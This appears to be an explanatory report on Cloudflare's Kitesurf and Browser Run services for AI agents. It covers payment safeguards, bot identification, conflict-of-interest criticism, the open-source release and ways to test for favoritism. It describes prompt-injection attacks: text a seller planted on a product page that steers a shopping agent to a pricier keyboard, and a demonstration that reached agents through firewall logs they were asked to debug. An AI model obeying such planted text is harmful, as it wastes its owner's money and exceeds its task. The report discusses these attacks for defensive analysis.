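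### Safeguards and their costs

A small allowance is the most dependable protection because it limits the loss whatever the cause of the mistake. If the wallet holds $10, the owner can lose at most $10. However, the owner has to add money more often, and the agent may stop in the middle of a job. A small allowance also can't cover expensive items, so it is more suitable for buying data than for buying goods such as keyboards.

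A list of permitted sellers would prevent planted text from getting the agent to pay a stranger, but it wouldn't stop a listed seller from charging twice. If the list includes a whole marketplace, the agent could still choose the $119 keyboard there. The owner also gives up the chance to discover new services, though this may be a smaller loss than Papper assumes, given how badly some models handled a long list of options.

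Human approval can catch a bad purchase before any money moves, but the person needs to see the alternatives. A request to approve a $119 keyboard looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know about the $89 offer. Approval is also too slow for tiny payments. At ten seconds each, approving the 500 payments in the data example would take 83 minutes and protect only $10. Goodwin recommends asking for approval only when the seller or the amount is unusual. That would save time, but it wouldn't have stopped any of those 500 payments.

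Records help most when software checks them before the next payment. *Agent Money Benchmark* recorded 141 scams, of which 112 were repeat charges or quotes above the list price. An agent could have avoided those 112 by checking its receipts for earlier charges and comparing each quote with the published price. Someone has to build that check, and it needs a clear description of every item, because a seller and an amount aren't enough to tell a duplicate charge from a second, different purchase.

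Records are also useful after a mistake. Goodwin advises keeping evidence of what the user reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, because a ticked box isn't enough. In the keyboard case, a saved copy of the product page could show that the seller had planted the text. That could support a claim, though it wouldn't reverse a stablecoin payment. Such copies take up storage and may contain private details about the shopper.

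## Can Cloudflare serve both agents and the sites that block them?

Cloudflare sells website owners tools to block bots and rents browsers to developers who run bots. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Announces Kitesurf, a Browser Engine for Agents* quotes a Reddit user, seventeencups, who called this "the most blatant 'playing both sides' I've seen in a while". On Hacker News, QuantumNomad_ asked whether Cloudflare would let these browsers past its own defenses or block them as it would a scraping bot from another provider.

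Cloudflare's stated policy gives them no exemption. The critics also worry more broadly that one company could supply too many of the parts an agent and a site need to deal with each other, which would remain a concern even if Cloudflare always followed its policy.

### How the browsers identify themselves

Cloudflare always identifies requests from Browser Run as bot traffic, according to the service's *FAQ*. Cloudflare staff have said this applies to Kitesurf as well as Chromium. Each site's owner decides whether to turn on bot protection.

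The user-agent string does little to identify these requests. By default, Quick Actions send the string for Chrome 119 on Windows, and customers can replace it. Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers*, updated three weeks after Kitesurf's launch, advises site owners not to rely on the string.

Browser Run also adds headers that customers can't remove or change. One marks the request as coming from Cloudflare's browser service, and another gives it a unique identifier. The rest hold a Web Bot Auth signature, which a site can check against Cloudflare's published keys. Customers also can't choose a new network address for each request.

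The signature proves that a request came from Browser Run, but not which customer sent it. An agent comparing keyboards and a program copying a newspaper's archive could both carry valid Browser Run signatures. In its public directory of bots, Cloudflare describes access to Browser Run as "intermediary", meaning end users can control what it does. So the signature wouldn't be enough for a shop like Amazon that wants to know whose agent is visiting.

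Cloudflare also gives bots numerical IDs that site owners can use in firewall rules. Browser Run has one ID for its crawling tool and another for everything else. The August list has no separate ID for Kitesurf, so an owner apparently can't use these IDs to allow Browser Run's Chromium and block Kitesurf. The August page may not have been updated for Kitesurf, because it describes the default string for longer sessions as that of "the underlying Chrome version", and Kitesurf doesn't run on Chrome.

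### What a site owner can do

A site owner can write a firewall rule that recognizes Browser Run by its ID. Cloudflare explains how to use such a rule to let Browser Run in, for customers who want to scan their own sites without interference from their bot protection. The rule requires an Enterprise plan because it uses data from Cloudflare's Bot Management product. A rule to block Browser Run by its ID would use the same data, so it presumably requires the same plan.

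Owners on cheaper plans can still use Cloudflare's more general bot protection. They can also set up their own server to refuse any request with Browser Run's headers, which works for sites outside Cloudflare's network too. Another bot could copy those headers, but the server would then block it as well. An owner who wants to admit Browser Run should check the signature instead, because it is much harder to fake.

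The Enterprise requirement is slight evidence against favoritism, since even customers who want to allow Browser Run on their own sites have to pay for the most expensive plan to make an exception for it. But it also weakens Cloudflare's claim to put site owners in control, because a small publisher that wants to block only this service may have to do so on its own server.

### What outsiders have observed

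All of this is Cloudflare's own account of its products, but two other companies that detect bots support part of it. DataDome's *Cloudflare Browser Rendering* rates the service as "verified", which means DataDome can identify it with high confidence. DataDome also reports that the service respects robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a site bots should not visit. DataDome bases these ratings on its own detection network, with human review. Fingerprint's *Cloudflare Browser Rendering* lists the service as "signed" and says Fingerprint can detect it.

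DataDome competes with Cloudflare in bot protection, so it has little reason to flatter the company. But both entries use the name Browser Run had until April, when it offered only Chromium. They also don't answer QuantumNomad_'s question, because DataDome's ability to recognize the service doesn't show how Cloudflare's own defenses treat it.

*Cloudflare Browser Run alternative*, a marketing page from Browserless, which rents out competing browsers, calls Browser Run suitable for "well-behaved crawling and agent workflows". A competitor probably wouldn't describe it this way if Browser Run were known for getting into sites that block other bots. Kitesurf also has difficulty with some bot challenges, which is consistent with this description, although those challenges may come from other companies' defenses.

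Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which bots are verified and its directory lists its own Browser Run as one of them. Verification concerns a bot's identity and doesn't entitle it to enter a site. But a site owner who chose to admit all verified bots would admit Browser Run and not a rival service still waiting for approval. Cloudflare could therefore favor its own browser by approving rivals slowly, without giving it a secret exemption.

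### Cloudflare's defense

Galilee and colleagues describe two possible futures for the web. In one, a few companies own discovery, identity and payments, and everyone else has to go through them. In the other, anyone can build on open standards and public code. They say Cloudflare is working toward the second by building on the standards x402, MCP, Web Bot Auth and PACT. Site owners would choose their own identity providers, payment processors and agent partners, and Cloudflare would be "one option, not the whole stack".

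They also promise that Cloudflare builds with the same systems as its customers and keeps no "privileged path" or early access to APIs for itself. That promise concerns the tools available to developers and doesn't directly cover how Cloudflare's bot defenses score a visitor, which was the subject of the Hacker News question. The FAQ is the better source on scoring.

Galilee and colleagues see no conflict between serving agents and protecting sites. In their view, a visitor's behavior matters more than whether it is a person or a program. They expect much of the bad behavior, such as copying millions of pages without paying, to decline once bots have a legitimate way to get what they need.

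It makes some sense for one company to serve both. A site that wants to admit a customer's agent and refuse a scraper needs a reliable way to tell them apart, and the agent's developer needs the site to have one. A company that sold only blocking tools would also be biased, because it would earn more if site owners saw every agent as a threat.

### The gate, the toll, the identity and the visitor

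Suppose an agent buys a sales figure for one cent from a data service on Cloudflare's network. If Cloudflare releases everything it has announced, it could supply a product for every step, though each has an alternative:

| Step | Cloudflare's product | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the site | Kitesurf | Lightpanda, or Chromium on another company's servers |
| The site decides whether to let it in | Bot protection | DataDome |
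| The agent shows who sent it | cloudflare.pay | A Web Bot Auth key on the owner's own domain |
| The site asks for a cent | Monetization Gateway | AWS's tool for charging agents |
| The agent pays | Cloudflare Wallets | A Coinbase wallet |

The alternatives support Cloudflare's claim to be one option among several. Critics can reply that most people accept whatever comes with the service they already use. Cloudflare's network is so large that changing one default setting can affect more sites than most competitors reach.

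Cloudflare could keep all its promises and still benefit if site owners became stricter with unknown bots. More agents would then need signatures, names and wallets, all of which Cloudflare offers. But stricter sites would also make Browser Run less useful to the developers who pay for it, so Cloudflare's interests are mixed.

This argument is older than Kitesurf. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion of Cloudflare's version of Web Bot Auth, mips_avatar wrote that the company wanted to be "the central chokepoint for agents" and was automatically enrolling customers in blocking them. Another user disagreed that this was shady. The claim about automatic enrollment seems to conflict with the FAQ, where Cloudflare says it doesn't enforce bot protection by default. Cloudflare may have changed its settings since then, or it may treat AI crawlers differently from other bots.

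Forkast makes the argument about the browser itself, writing that "whoever owns the agent runtime owns the distribution layer" and that Cloudflare is building infrastructure every agent will need. The second claim is an exaggeration, since agents already run on other companies' browsers and many tasks don't need a browser.

Forkast is more persuasive about security. It describes a demonstration in which Tenet Security used Cloudflare's firewall logs to attack AI agents that were asked to debug the logs. A log of blocked requests can contain text the attacker wrote, so that text may still reach an agent even when the firewall blocks the attack. A company that supplies both the firewall and the agents' browser has more of these connections to protect.

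#### Cloudflare's own complaint about Google

Cloudflare has objected to a similar double role at Google. It argues that publishers can't realistically block Google's search crawler, so they have to let Google use their content in AI features that send them very little traffic. Cloudflare sees this as a problem for competition as well as for publishers.

By that standard, Cloudflare's position is less troubling than Google's. A publisher that refuses Google's crawler loses its place in search results, but under Cloudflare's stated policy, a site that refuses Browser Run can keep using the rest of Cloudflare's network as before. The two positions would be much closer if Cloudflare required sites to admit its browser to use the Monetization Gateway, or gave a discount to those that did.

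### How open is the open-source release?

Cloudflare titled its November announcement "Kitesurf is now open source", and the title is accurate. The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone, including a competitor, change the code and sell a product based on it. If Cloudflare lost interest in Kitesurf or made later versions private, people could keep using the versions already published.

Developers can run a copy on their own computers fairly easily. Zorz counts four commands once the required tools are installed, and Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Open-Sources Kitesurf, Its Lightweight Browser Engine for AI Agents* (2026) confirms that local development doesn't require deploying to Cloudflare. The engine is open source, but the documented way to put a copy online requires a Cloudflare account and a paid Workers plan.

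The different parts of the hosted browser are open to different degrees:

| Part | Can others use it without Cloudflare's service? |
|---|---|
| Kitesurf's engine | Yes, at least on their own computer |
| workerd, the program that runs code for Workers | Yes |
| Dynamic Workers on Cloudflare's network | No |
| Browser Run's Quick Actions | No |
| Browser Run's signature | No, because Cloudflare holds the private key |

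#### Could it run on another company's servers?

Kitesurf could probably run outside Cloudflare on a small scale. It already runs on a laptop through Wrangler, Cloudflare's tool for developing Workers, so Wrangler must provide some local form of the on-demand isolates that Kitesurf needs. The same setup should work on a server rented from another company. Cloudflare has published workerd under the Apache 2.0 license, which would allow this.

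Running a dependable service for many customers would be much harder, because Wrangler's local mode is meant for development. An operator would have to spread sessions over many machines, restart the ones that failed, and isolate hostile pages from each other and from the rest of the system. Workers does much of this for Cloudflare. Cloudflare's release notes cover only a developer's own computer and a Cloudflare account, so anyone using another host would have to work out the rest.

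Browserless advertises its browsers as a way to avoid "locking you into Cloudflare". Agent developers face little lock-in, because Kitesurf and its rivals accept many of the same CDP commands, and switching may require little more than changing the address in a script. Developers who want to run the engine themselves face more, because Kitesurf's design depends on Workers throughout.

#### Who answers for a copy?

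The published engine has no login of its own, which is reasonable because the developers it is meant for often have a login system already. Cloudflare recommends its own product, Cloudflare Access, but accepts any other authentication layer. If an operator runs a copy without one, strangers can browse through it, and a site that complains about their traffic may reach an owner who didn't send it.

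Cloudflare made its promises about identification for Browser Run, without mentioning copies that other people run. A copy can't produce Browser Run's signature without Cloudflare's private key. An honest operator could sign requests with their own key. Sites would learn more from that signature than from Browser Run's, because it would point to the operator instead of to a service with many customers.

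#### Who can change it?

Cloudflare accepts outside contributions but controls what goes into its version. Contributors must open an issue and get a maintainer to vouch for them before submitting code. Copes recommends that the issue include a small page that reproduces the problem. Cloudflare says the team has limited capacity for reviews. Many open-source projects have similar rules, and anyone who disagrees with the team can develop a separate version.

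Kitesurf also uses code from Blitz, a project that supplies much of its page rendering, and some Reddit users asked why Cloudflare hadn't contributed its improvements back. InfoQ reports that Nico Burns, who created Blitz, told Hacker News users in August that he had heard Cloudflare intended to. If it does, other browsers built on Blitz will benefit, even those that never run on Workers. Cloudflare's contributions will be visible in Blitz's public record of changes.

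### What would show favoritism?

The published code doesn't show how Cloudflare's defenses treat its browser, because the defenses are a separate product. To find out, a site owner could turn on Cloudflare's bot protection on a test site, send the same requests from Browser Run's Chromium and from a rival service's Chromium that also signs its requests, and compare how the protection treats each. Using Chromium for both would keep Kitesurf's technical limits from affecting the result.

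If Cloudflare challenged 15 of 50 visits from Browser Run and 18 of 50 from the rival, the difference could easily be chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the numbers were 300 and 360 out of 1,000 each, but the rival might still have a worse record of abuse, so the owner would have to repeat the test with several rivals and different settings. No statistics would be needed if an owner blocked Browser Run by its ID and its requests still got through, because either the rule would be faulty or Cloudflare would be breaking its stated policy.

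Other evidence would have to come from Cloudflare, which could publish how often it challenges each signed service, how long each one waited for verification, and why it rejected any. If the data showed that Cloudflare treated similar services alike, that would be good evidence of neutrality, especially if an outside auditor had checked it. If Browser Run was verified in days while comparable rivals waited months, the critics would have a strong case.

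Once the wallets are available, sellers and developers could also test whether an agent with a Cloudflare wallet pays lower fees on the gateway than one with a Coinbase wallet. They could test whether a cloudflare.pay name lets an agent skip bot checks that an equally well-documented agent on its own domain has to pass.
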